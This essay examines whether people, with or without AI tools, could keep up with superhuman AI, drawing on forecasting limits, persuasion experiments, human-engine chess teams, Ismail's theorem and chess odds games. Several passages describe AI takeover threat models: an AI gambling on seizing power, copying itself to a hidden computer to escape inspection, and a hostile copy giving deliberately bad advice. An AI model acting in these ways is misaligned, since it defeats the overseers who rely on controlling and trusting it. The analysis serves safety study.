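Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but calls forecasting "a great test case". If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stays there, he thinks they may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If AI goes far beyond that level, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. He wrote in July 2026 that people would have a good idea of the outcome in a year and a decisive answer in two. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

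Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. He co-wrote a 2010 study which found that the typical error of prediction markets was only about 3 per cent smaller than that of very simple statistical models for sports results, and 6 per cent smaller for film revenues. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Reeves concludes that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A match between two top teams, for example, is roughly a coin flip, and knowing more about the players hardly helps.

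Alexander objects that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams even and games unpredictable, because nobody would watch a contest with an obvious winner. Even so, in the 2010 data, moving from a simple model to a market improved predictions half as much as moving from knowing only who was playing at home to knowing both teams' records. Reeves and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection by checking games between a winning team and a losing one, which should have been easier to predict. The markets' advantage was still small. Alexander answers with Metaculus's results. Predicting 50 per cent for everything gives a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets beat that by 0.04, and Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13, so geopolitics is evidently more predictable than sport. The professionals' remaining error is about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that is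 irreducible.

To guess where the limit might be, Alexander uses a Metaculus scale on which the average person is at about 0, professionals are at 35, the best human team is somewhere between 40 and 50, and a perfect score is 100. He tries three comparisons:

- If the best AI improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach 56.
- If it improved on the best human team by as much as that team improved on earlier superforecasters, it would reach 65.
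- If the best human forecasters were as far from the limit as the best human chess players are, it would reach 85. Alexander measures the distance in chess by the handicap at which engines still beat people, which he rounds to three pawns.

The chess comparison assumes that human limitations are as serious in forecasting as they are in chess, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Alexander acknowledges that the arithmetic is rough and that he relied on AI for some of it, but the three comparisons still give a sense of what "meaningfully outperform" could mean. He imagines a market that puts an event at 50 per cent when the event is going to happen. On average, a forecaster at 56 on the scale would give it 54 per cent, and a forecaster at 85 would give it 62 per cent.

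Alexander's most cautious estimate, of four percentage points, would be meaningful by most standards, because the average includes the occasions when a good forecaster leans the wrong way. A well-calibrated forecaster who said 64 per cent half the time and 36 per cent the other half would average just 54 per cent on the events that happened. Someone who could do this whenever a market stood at 50 per cent would win 64 per cent of their even-money bets, which is an enormous advantage.

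Reeves's larger objection is that a plateau in forecasting would show little about AI's other abilities. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting", so he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have picked the exception. In the children's game Candy Land, the cards decide everything, so no AI will ever be better at it than a four-year-old, but nobody would find that reassuring about AI in general. His prediction about forecasting covers only the next couple of years, and he adds that a true superintelligence might prove it wrong.

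Reeves has the better argument on this point. If AI forecasters stop improving near the human level, the randomness of politics would explain it, and that randomness doesn't affect how well an AI could write software or find flaws in it. A plateau would support Narayanan and Kapoor only for tasks in which chance plays a similar part. It would be more informative if AI forecasters far surpassed people. Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as a clear example of people performing near the limit, so their judgement about examples less favourable to their case would then deserve much less trust.

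### What a small edge is worth

Even if the ceiling is low, a small advantage can have large effects when it applies many times. Suppose a gambler makes bets at even money, wins 52 per cent of them, and stakes 4 per cent of their capital each time. Their capital then grows at an average logarithmic rate of

0.52 ln(1.04) + 0.48 ln(0.96) ≈ 0.0008

per bet. This is less than a tenth of one per cent, and over 100 bets it hardly matters. The gambler has roughly a four in ten chance of being behind at that point. After 10,000 bets, though, the typical result is *e*⁸, or about 3,000 times the starting capital, and the chance of being behind is about 2 per cent. In chess, a 52 per cent expected score corresponds to a rating lead of 14 points, which few spectators would notice.

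AI can forecast much faster and more cheaply than people, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. Even an AI that is no better than a person on any one question can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Alexander asked one AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost him 8 dollars. A team of human superforecasters might have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands. The AI answered 7 per cent, and a human superforecaster he consulted said 5 to 10.

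One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned 35 dollars into 2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believed him and asked whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. In real markets, each bet moves the price and losers eventually leave. The calculation above assumes instead that someone will always take the other side of the bet at the same odds, however rich the gambler becomes.

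It also assumes that no single bet can ruin the gambler. That might hold for an AI that quietly made money or won a long run of small commercial decisions, but it would not hold for one that had to stake everything on a single attempt to seize power. That AI could not build up a small advantage over many bets, so a 52 per cent chance of winning would leave it with a 48 per cent chance of losing everything.

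### Chaos and steering

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson give a physical reason to expect a low ceiling on forecasting skill. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so most knowledge of its present state soon becomes useless for predicting its future. Weather, which Barak and Edelman also used as an example, becomes unpredictable in this way after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson argue that this limits any intelligence bound by physics, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement.

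Because errors in forecasting a chaotic system grow exponentially, better measurement extends the forecast only slightly. If the error doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A superintelligence might still predict the system's statistics better than people do, just as a climatologist can know how wet April usually is without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th. But in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably, so even they can't be forecast.

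Several people who commented on their essay replied that an agent can often steer a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. A good pinball player, for example, just keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. One commenter added that chaos helps an agent that understands a system well enough, since a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later.

Others pointed out that an agent can't control a system further ahead than it can predict the effects of its own pushes, so it has to keep watching and correcting. If it loses contact, the system drifts off course. If other agents are also steering, they can cancel a push as soon as they notice it, which takes much less intelligence than planning the push did. They can also make themselves hard to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers.

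The argument from chaos therefore counts strongly against a single clever act that sets off a long chain of planned consequences, but much less against an AI that stays involved and reacts faster than its opponents. Such an AI would need to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action, which is a slightly different skill from the one most contests measure. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions of this type about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters.

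Conditional forecasts are also hard to score because we can observe only what followed from the choice somebody actually made. Although conditional forecasting matters most in the real world, the institute has had to turn to Freeciv to measure it. Freeciv is a strategy game with a closed world, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

### Persuasion

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, lasting control over a person, because it couldn't foresee how they would react to everything it said. A commenter replied that people are easy to manipulate, and that many people already manipulate others without any theory of the brain. These points can both be true, because a fraudster can respond to what a victim says without having predicted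 it. Another commenter was somewhat reassured by the idea that an influence which needs constant reinforcement would fade if the person went away for a while, though this is less reassuring when people carry the AI with them on their phones.

The AI Futures Project argues that human skill is not an upper limit in general, and it applies this argument to persuasion as well. It points out that someone who knew only their own village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Reeves rejects forecasting as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view but tentatively accepts persuasion as one. He reports getting answers from current AI models that AI is already superhuman at persuasion, but he doesn't believe them.

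Experiments have begun to compare AI and human persuasion directly. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate set topics online, some against another person and some against GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. This is a clear lead, but it concerns opinions on debate topics, and the human debaters had no special training.

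*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports a result closer to the prediction. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader chatted with them and argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants followed Claude's advice more often than the human persuaders', whether the advice was right or wrong, and they earned less when Claude steered them towards wrong answers.

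Participants who gave a wrong answer when a right one paid were acting against their own interest in a small way, but they didn't know it and had little to lose. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but were not professionals. Neither experiment tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Such a test would have an AI compete with experienced negotiators, salespeople or fraudsters, preferably in teams, to persuade people to give up something they would seriously regret losing. Researchers can't ethically run the most informative version, so evidence about it may come mainly from crime.

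The prediction also compares persuaders only by skill, but for some purposes the number of people they can approach matters more. An AI that had to win over one particular official would need to be very persuasive. It could need much less skill if any of a million people would do. If only one in 100,000 would agree to a harmful request from a competent human fraudster, an equally skilled AI that approached all million could expect ten to agree.

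## Whether people with tools and AI can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are about AI competing against people who have only simple tools. In a real conflict, people would use the best AI they had, and many sceptics of AI takeover expect this to close most of the gap between people and the AI they faced. Chess has the longest record of how such partnerships perform, because people and engines have played as teams since 1998. For some years, these teams beat engines playing alone. Later, adding a human no longer improved on the engine's play, though accounts disagree about when this changed.

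### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which players consult an engine during the game but choose their own moves. He played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998 against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. Each had an hour a game and a copy of the engine Fritz 5, and they drew 3–3.

Freestyle tournaments went further by letting entrants use any engine, book or adviser. Entrants could also have a computer play without a human, so the results gave some idea of what a person added. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. It also owned Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware that most people expected to win the first event.

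ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that a 16-processor Hydra playing without human help scored 3.5 out of 8 and finished 24th of about 43. A larger Hydra with a human operator scored 4, but its team had installed a barely tested version two days earlier. An unknown entrant called ZackS scored 6.5, one point ahead of everyone else. When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

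Four days later ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster helped by computers and a strong colleague. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified ZackS as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. Stephen had earlier said his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server. The pair evidently won by knowing how to use engines, since nearly all their opponents knew more about chess.

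This was a single tournament, though writers have cited it ever since as proof that people and machines do best together. If half of all games are drawn, luck alone gives an eight-game score a standard deviation of about one point, and the best of 43 entrants has usually been lucky. An entry running on Hydra won the second event. In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came only sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The winners were Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an International Master. So the best teams still had an edge in 2007, but an unaided machine could already finish ahead of most teams.

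### When the human stopped helping

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan looked for firmer evidence by using Stockfish 4 to check the moves of freestyle entrants and of engines in computer-only events from 2005 to 2008. Each group supplied about half the sample, so if they had played equally well, each should have filled about half of any ranking. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when Regan ranked both groups by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by the average size of their errors.

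Errors are a better guide to strength than agreement with Stockfish, because a player can pick a different move from Stockfish's without making a mistake. A team that compares several engines may also tend to pick the move most engines choose. But the engines with the smallest errors had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds a move. Regan's figures are consistent with a modest advantage for the teams at equal speed, but don't support a larger one.

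The economist Tyler Cowen had praised human-computer teams in a book that used Regan's earlier data. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he reported that experienced players on an engine forum now doubted whether a person added anything to an engine in 90-minute games. They thought a person still helped when players had a day for each move. In one-minute games, people had been useless for some time.

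According to Cowen, a good operator could point the engine towards promising lines, tell it when to stop thinking, prepare traps in an opponent's known openings, and look harder at positions where two engines disagreed. Most of this gets harder as engines improve. Disagreements between engines remain useful the longest, but the operator has to look deeper to find them and has more trouble telling which engine to trust when both are almost perfect.

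Popular accounts often give 2013 as the year when the human partner became useless, and Cowen's report supports that date for games lasting a few hours. In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that a human-AI team with a good operator could beat the top machines. That year, an engine won a large freestyle tournament, and the best human-AI team came third.

Slow games took longer to change. In correspondence chess, players may spend days or weeks on a move, and the international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). A few years earlier, he could still beat opponents by out-researching them. In one game, a respected opening book recommended castling, and the engines of the time also favoured it because it kept an extra pawn, but the resulting endgame was a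 draw. Edwards found a rook move whose benefit lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate, and it led to a different endgame, which he won.

Engines based on neural networks then removed most such chances. In the championship final, Edwards tried to squeeze one opponent by shuffling his pieces behind a fixed wall of pawns. It took him 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance, and the next step would have taken so long that the fifty-move rule would have allowed a draw first. He tried another plan, but the game ended in a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that he spent thousands of hours trying without success to win one game in that final. One of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have abandoned nearly all his games.

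Gian-Maria Tani, who runs the federation's title tournaments, writes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) that the 33rd final ended with 126 draws and ten wins, all ten against a former champion who had died during the event. Ten players shared the title. By August 2026, the players in the 34th final had finished 54 per cent of their games and drawn them all, according to Tani's 2026 report of the same title.

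| Years | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | First PAL/CSS freestyle | Human-AI team first, unaided Hydra 24th in the main stage |
| 2007 | Sixth PAL/CSS freestyle | Unaided machine first in qualifying, sixth in the final |
| 2017 | Infinity Chess freestyle | Engine first, best human-AI team third |
| 2020–22 | 32nd correspondence final | One ordinary win in 120 games, leaving out Edwards's two wins and the forfeits |
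| 2022–25 | 33rd correspondence final | No wins except those caused by a player's death |
| 2024– | 34th correspondence final | About 57 games finished, all drawn |

Nobody enters an unaided engine in a correspondence final, so these results don't directly compare a team with an engine. They do show that differences in skill between the best human operators no longer decide games. A person might still improve an occasional move, but if chess is a draw with good play, this will hardly ever win a game. The change came in about 2013 for games lasting a few hours and in the early 2020s for games lasting a few years.

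A person relaying an engine's moves can also do slightly worse than the engine alone. In the comments on *We Are the God of the Gaps*, a poem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on his blog, one reader pointed out that anybody with Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish. Aaronson replied that he had meant improving on Stockfish, since anyone can copy its moves. The essayist Gwern Branwen added that even copying isn't safe, because players have lost games by clicking on the wrong square. Edwards's win through a clerical error is an example.

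### What "humans will have AI too" assumes

The history of human-computer chess teams seems to favour the pessimists, but it is also reassuring that none of the correspondence finalists loses, even though they contribute very little to their moves. Anyone with a good desktop computer and some patience can draw against the best-equipped opponent in the world.

Call the hostile AI *M* and the AI that people can use *A*. That *M* outperforms people doesn't imply that it outperforms people who are using *A*. Barak and Edelman's contest between two firms relies on this difference. To conclude that people with *A* would be a fair match for *M*, however, we need four premises:

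1. People would still have *A* during the conflict.
2. *A* would be nearly as capable as *M* at whatever decides the conflict.
3. *A* would do what its users wanted.
4. People could use *A* without losing much of its ability through delay or bad decisions.

A correspondence player can take every premise but the last for granted. The rules permit engines, every finalist can get a strong one, and Stockfish doesn't favor either player. The last premise depends on the player, who has days to get each move right. Results from chess teams are therefore some evidence of how well people use an AI, but almost no evidence of whether they would have a loyal and capable one when they needed it.

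### Ismail's theorem

The economist Mehmet Ismail turned a version of the argument into a theorem in *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022). The paper covers finite games in which two players take turns and both can see everything that has happened. Unlike chess, some of these games allow both players to gain. One player outperforms the other if their expected payoff is higher over a series of games in which the two swap roles, however long the series.

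Ismail calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human doesn't outperform it in any game, and experts wouldn't judge its play to be below the human average in any game. He then makes three assumptions about the human:

- Access: at any point in a game, the human can read and copy the AI's source code, and so knows its strategy, but can't alter it.
- Rationality: the human chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the AI's.
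- Freedom of the mind: the AI can't copy the human's brain or use a copy to predict what the human will do.

Ismail concludes that if all three hold, no superhuman AI can exist. One game that such an AI couldn't handle is enough to prove this, and he uses the centipede game, which economists have studied for decades. In a simple version, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, for up to ten steps. Whoever stops at step *t* gets *t* + 1 points and the other player gets *t* − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 and the other gets 12.

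At step 10, stopping earns 11 points and continuing earns 10, so a rational player stops. The other player can foresee this and does better by stopping at step 9. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the game ends at step 1 with 2 points for one player and none for the other. In experiments with long versions, though, most people continue at their first opportunity and earn far more.

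This leaves the AI with two bad options. If it nearly always stops immediately, it earns less than ordinary people do, and experts would call its play below average. If it tends to continue, a human who has read its code can stop just before it does. If the AI plans to stop at step 6, for example, the human can stop at step 5 and win 6 points to 4.

The proof is less secure against an AI that acts at random. In the ten-step version, suppose the AI stops at its first opportunity 60 per cent of the time and otherwise never stops. A human who maximises their own points will average 9.8 over a pair of games with the roles swapped, and the AI will average 10.6. The human can still outscore the AI by stopping at once whenever they move first, but they would earn fewer points, and Ismail's rational human wouldn't accept that. The theorem seems to need different payoffs or a human who tries to maximise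 their lead over the AI.

Even if repaired, the theorem would exclude only AI that is superhuman in Ismail's strict sense. An AI that did badly at the centipede game but outperformed people at everything else would not meet his definition and could still be extremely dangerous. The useful part of the argument is the more general point that someone who can see an opponent's strategy can prepare a reply to it. For example, access to KataGo's network helped a program that plays Go badly to beat it. But that program needed long training to find a winning reply, whereas Ismail's rational human has one immediately.

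### Who would have access

Ismail accepts that an AI might be superhuman if people lacked access to it, because they would then have to guess its strategy and respond to that guess. Of the argument's assumptions, access seems the least likely to hold in a conflict.

The simplest way people with tools and AI could fail to keep up is if a developer keeps its best system to itself. Ismail recommends making research on such systems widely accessible, if not public. That would help people prepare for a hostile AI, but it would also give a powerful system to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

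In Ismail's games the AI also waits while the human studies its code. In chess, human help depended heavily on having that kind of time. An operator who could improve on an engine with a day per move was useless with a minute per game. In a fast-moving cyberattack, people would have to let their own AI respond without checking its actions, and whether it reliably acted in their interests would then matter much more than their judgement.

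People couldn't confirm that loyalty by reading the code. A modern AI system consists mostly of numbers set by training, and people learn what it will do mainly by running it. They could ask a copy of the hostile AI for the best reply to its strategy, but the copy would presumably share its aims and might deliberately give bad advice. A weaker system that people trusted would be safer to consult, though it might miss the best reply.

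Finally, the AI would be the opponent, so it would have a strong reason to stop people from inspecting it. Ismail's theorem requires that people can inspect the AI at any point during the game. An AI that had moved a copy of itself to a computer nobody knew about could change its plans after the last inspection. Developers can guard against this in advance by controlling where a system runs and keeping records of each version. If those controls held, people would have much of what the theorem assumes, but they would also have kept much of their control over the AI.

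### Is it true by definition?

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor point out that humans will keep up with AI by definition if any AI they use counts as part of human ability. A train passenger travels as fast as the train, but that speed doesn't measure how fast people can run.

The best reply is that the outcome of a conflict depends on whose aims the skill serves, not who supplies it. Someone with an excellent lawyer can win a lawsuit without knowing any law. On this view, "humans will have AI too" means that people will have AI comparable to a hostile system and that it will do as they ask. This is a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

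The reply gives up the idea that human ability grows along with AI, and it makes people's safety depend on whether their tools work well and act in their interest. A client who understands no law can't tell whether their lawyer is working for the other side. Researchers can separately investigate how much of a check people provide by comparing how people alone, AI alone, and the two together perform on the same task.

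### People and AI together outside chess

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few used anything like a current model.

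Some arithmetic shows why a stronger AI is harder to help. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A person checks every answer, corrects a share *r* of the AI's mistakes, and spoils a share *w* of its right answers. The final answer will be right in a share

*a* − *aw* + (1 − *a*)*r*

of cases, so the person helps only if *w* is less than *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*. The table applies this to a person who can correct a third of the AI's mistakes, which would be impressive if the AI were good.

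| AI's accuracy alone | Share of right answers the person can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 22% |
| 83% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

The person's skill is the same in every row. As the AI improves, the person has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, so they go from improving the results to making them worse. Something like this probably happened in chess.

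Later studies of doctors show that the outcome also depends on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group, so the doctors who could consult it gained only 2 of those 16 points. In a 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care. This time GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, which brought them level with GPT-4 alone, with no sign that they did better.

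The gap between doctors and AI can be much wider than this. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

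The physicians had reference materials but no AI, so the study shows that ordinary tools don't close the gap. It didn't test how physicians would do with MAI-DxO. If they followed its advice every time, they would presumably reach 83 per cent on the hard cases. To do better, they would have to meet the demanding standard in the table. The physicians were also generalists, who aren't the strongest human comparison for cases that a journal picked for their difficulty. A hospital would send many of those patients to a specialist.

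### Defenders with AI

Unlike a diagnosis, a conflict involves an opponent, who would also have AI. An episode in October 2026 came closer to such a conflict. It involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), security researchers audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

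News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) records that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

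The defenders did well here, and AI helped them find the flaws first. They also had advantages unrelated to skill, since PHP's developers could change the official code and the BBC could restrict its own website without asking anyone. But the attackers were presumably people limited to the AI they could get, and five days is a short time to judge the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that the strongest models can take over a hardened test network unaided, so defenders can't count on finding flaws first every time.

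### What a person can still contribute

In 2018 Gwern Branwen predicted that in any partnership between a person and a machine, the person would become a liability within ten years. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, shared the comment on LessWrong, where a reader objected that one can't generalise from games with few options and full information to everything people do. Branwen replied that in that case Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from them either, and he is right that the objection applies to both sides. Unlike chess players, though, people in other work may have information that the machine lacks or control more than the next move, so the prediction might fail there.

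Outside chess, people often know things that an AI doesn't. Wei, in *What's left for humans?*, gives the example of venture capital, where success depends partly on knowledge that people share only within small circles. He sees no way for AI to win where people guard that knowledge closely. This advantage doesn't require any skill at the task, so it could last even if AI became far better at analysis. But it is easy to lose, because people get better advice by telling an AI what they know. Every investor who pastes confidential notes into a chatbot gives away some of that advantage.

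People can also help if they are good at judging when the AI is wrong, even if they couldn't do its job. One of Aaronson's readers, Joseph Conlon, described how this worked in chess in 2022. Stockfish calculated deeply, while Leela, an engine built on AlphaZero's principles, was better at long-term planning. When they disagreed, a player far weaker than either could sensibly trust Stockfish in open positions and Leela in blocked ones. This method might work with any two AI systems that have different weaknesses. It fails when both make the same mistake, as the Go programs all did against the cyclic attack, and it is least useful against systems that agree because they have the same goal.

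Authority helps in a different way, without improving the AI's answers. A board can refuse a plan it doesn't understand, and a website's owner can take the site offline. These powers work even against a much cleverer opponent, as long as the people and machines that carry out the orders still obey them. But each use has a drawback. The BBC's readers lost access to its site, and a board that rejects every plan it can't follow will reject some good ones. Companies competing on speed will want to reduce these losses by letting AI act first and report afterwards, and each time they do, they give up some of their authority without any conflict.

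## Whether a resource advantage can offset superior skill

At the start of a conflict with an AI, people would own nearly all the world's weapons, factories and power stations, in addition to having authority. Chess odds games, in which the stronger side starts without certain pieces, test how far a head start makes up for weaker play. titotal used them to answer Miles's comparison of humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster.

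### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at its highest level on the free chess site Lichess. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering a queen. The method was to leave nothing undefended and to exchange pieces at every chance. On the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so Stockfish began with 30 points to titotal's 39. If the two sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 18 to 27. A 30 per cent advantage has grown to 50 per cent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

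Playing without its two bishops, Stockfish won the first and third games against titotal and lost the second and fourth. Rook odds should be only slightly harder for titotal, since a rook is worth one point less than two bishops, but titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed some 30 more to win. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game, so Stockfish could attack in the opening as if the sides were even, and it had usually won back most of the difference before titotal's extra rook came into play. titotal lost every game at knight odds.

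The Elo formula, run backwards, turns these results into rating points. An expected score of *s* corresponds to a rating lead of

400 log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

so a 90 per cent score corresponds to a lead of 382 points. titotal was nominally 2,449 points behind Stockfish, which means that the extra queen made up about 2,830.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Nominal value | titotal's win rate | Rating gap made up |
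|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 90% | about 2,800 |
| Two bishops | 6 | 50% | about 2,450 |
| Rook | 5 | 2% | about 1,800 |

This calculation is rough because four or ten games are too few to establish a win rate, and Stockfish's rating comes from games against other engines. The formula also doesn't account for who is using the extra piece, which matters a great deal.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, is rated about 2400 and expects an even match when he starts without a knight against a student rated 1800. An 1800 player can give the same handicap to a 1400 player, a 1400 player to an 1100, and an 1100 player to a 900. The knight is therefore worth 600 rating points at the top of this range and 200 at the bottom. Among eight-year-olds it is worth perhaps 50. Weak players blunder pieces so often that starting a piece ahead seldom decides the game. titotal's father, a strong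 tournament player, often won without his queen when titotal was a child.

Some advantages take more skill to use than others. *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate* analysed 100 million Lichess games and found that simple advantages, such as an extra pawn, helped weak and strong players by similar amounts. But having two minor pieces (knights or bishops) against a rook made players rated 1000 to 1200 only about 8 per cent more likely to win, while it made players above 2200 about 35 per cent more likely to win.

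On Kaufman's ladder, a knight is worth about 300 rating points to a player of titotal's strength. It is hard to see how a rook could be worth 1,800 unless Stockfish was using its superior skill poorly.

### Engines that play for human mistakes

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. This works well from an equal position, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so the method doesn't favor moves that would confuse a person.

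*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the risk of exploiting an opponent's habits. A player who picks at random can't be exploited, but also can't take advantage of an opponent who always throws rock. Throwing paper every time would beat that opponent, but could lose to anyone who notices. The odds versions of Leela, the engine built on AlphaZero's principles, take this risk. They retreat from exchanges even when this worsens their position, and they steer for pawn structures that people have rarely seen. People usually don't punish such moves, though an engine as strong as Leela probably would.

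Volunteers trained these versions for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they started from an existing Leela network and had it play knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players. Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, puts the number of training games at 100,000 to 500,000 per network in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In the training games, one colour always gives the odds and the other always plays like a person, so the network learns which mistakes to expect as well as how to play a piece down.

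*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Leela also played worse at odds if it searched for too long, because looking deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". It then chose whatever moves would last longest against Stockfish. For a while the volunteers dealt with this by limiting Leela to 800 positions a move at queen odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) presents a better solution. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search focuses more and more on the opponent's best replies as it finds them. Joshi's version stops adjusting after a small number of visits to a position. It then keeps considering the opponent's replies, including the bad ones, in the same proportions, while still searching deeper for its own best moves. Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

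| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the change was worth about 150 rating points.

An opponent like this would have been much harder for titotal. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated in early 2024, before the special training, that Leela without its queen played rapid games at a Lichess rating of about 1800. titotal's Lichess rapid rating was 1600, so titotal's expected score would be 24 per cent instead of 90. By that December, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the bot performed at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time allowed. Even at 2000, it would reduce titotal's expected score to 9 per cent. The developers also estimated that each point of missing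 material lowered Leela's rating by roughly 70 points, so a missing queen would lower it by about 630. Stockfish lost 2,800 points against titotal mostly because of how it played.

### What strong players need

The special training improved Leela's results against grandmasters within a year. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two knight-odds matches against players with almost the same rating. David Navara comfortably beat the first version in March 2024, and Awonder Liang lost to the retrained version that December.

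| Date | Player | Leela's handicap | Player's time | Player's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Fast, mixed | 6 wins, 2 losses, 2 draws |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 2 wins, 14 losses, 2 draws |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Fast, mixed | 1 win, 6 losses, 7 draws |
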